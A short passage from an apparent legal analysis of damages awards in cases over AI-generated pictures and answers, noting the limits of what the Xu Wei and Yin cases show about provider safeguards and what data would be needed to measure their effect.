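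The low awards are weaker evidence because larger ones may be unpublished. Xu Wei's explanation suggests that awards for a single generated picture or answer will probably stay low, but Yin's case shows that they need not be low when the claimant can cite a market price. The cases cannot show how often providers take the precautions courts expect, or how much harm those precautions prevent. Finding out would require comparable figures on complaints and infringing outputs from before and after companies changed their safeguards.
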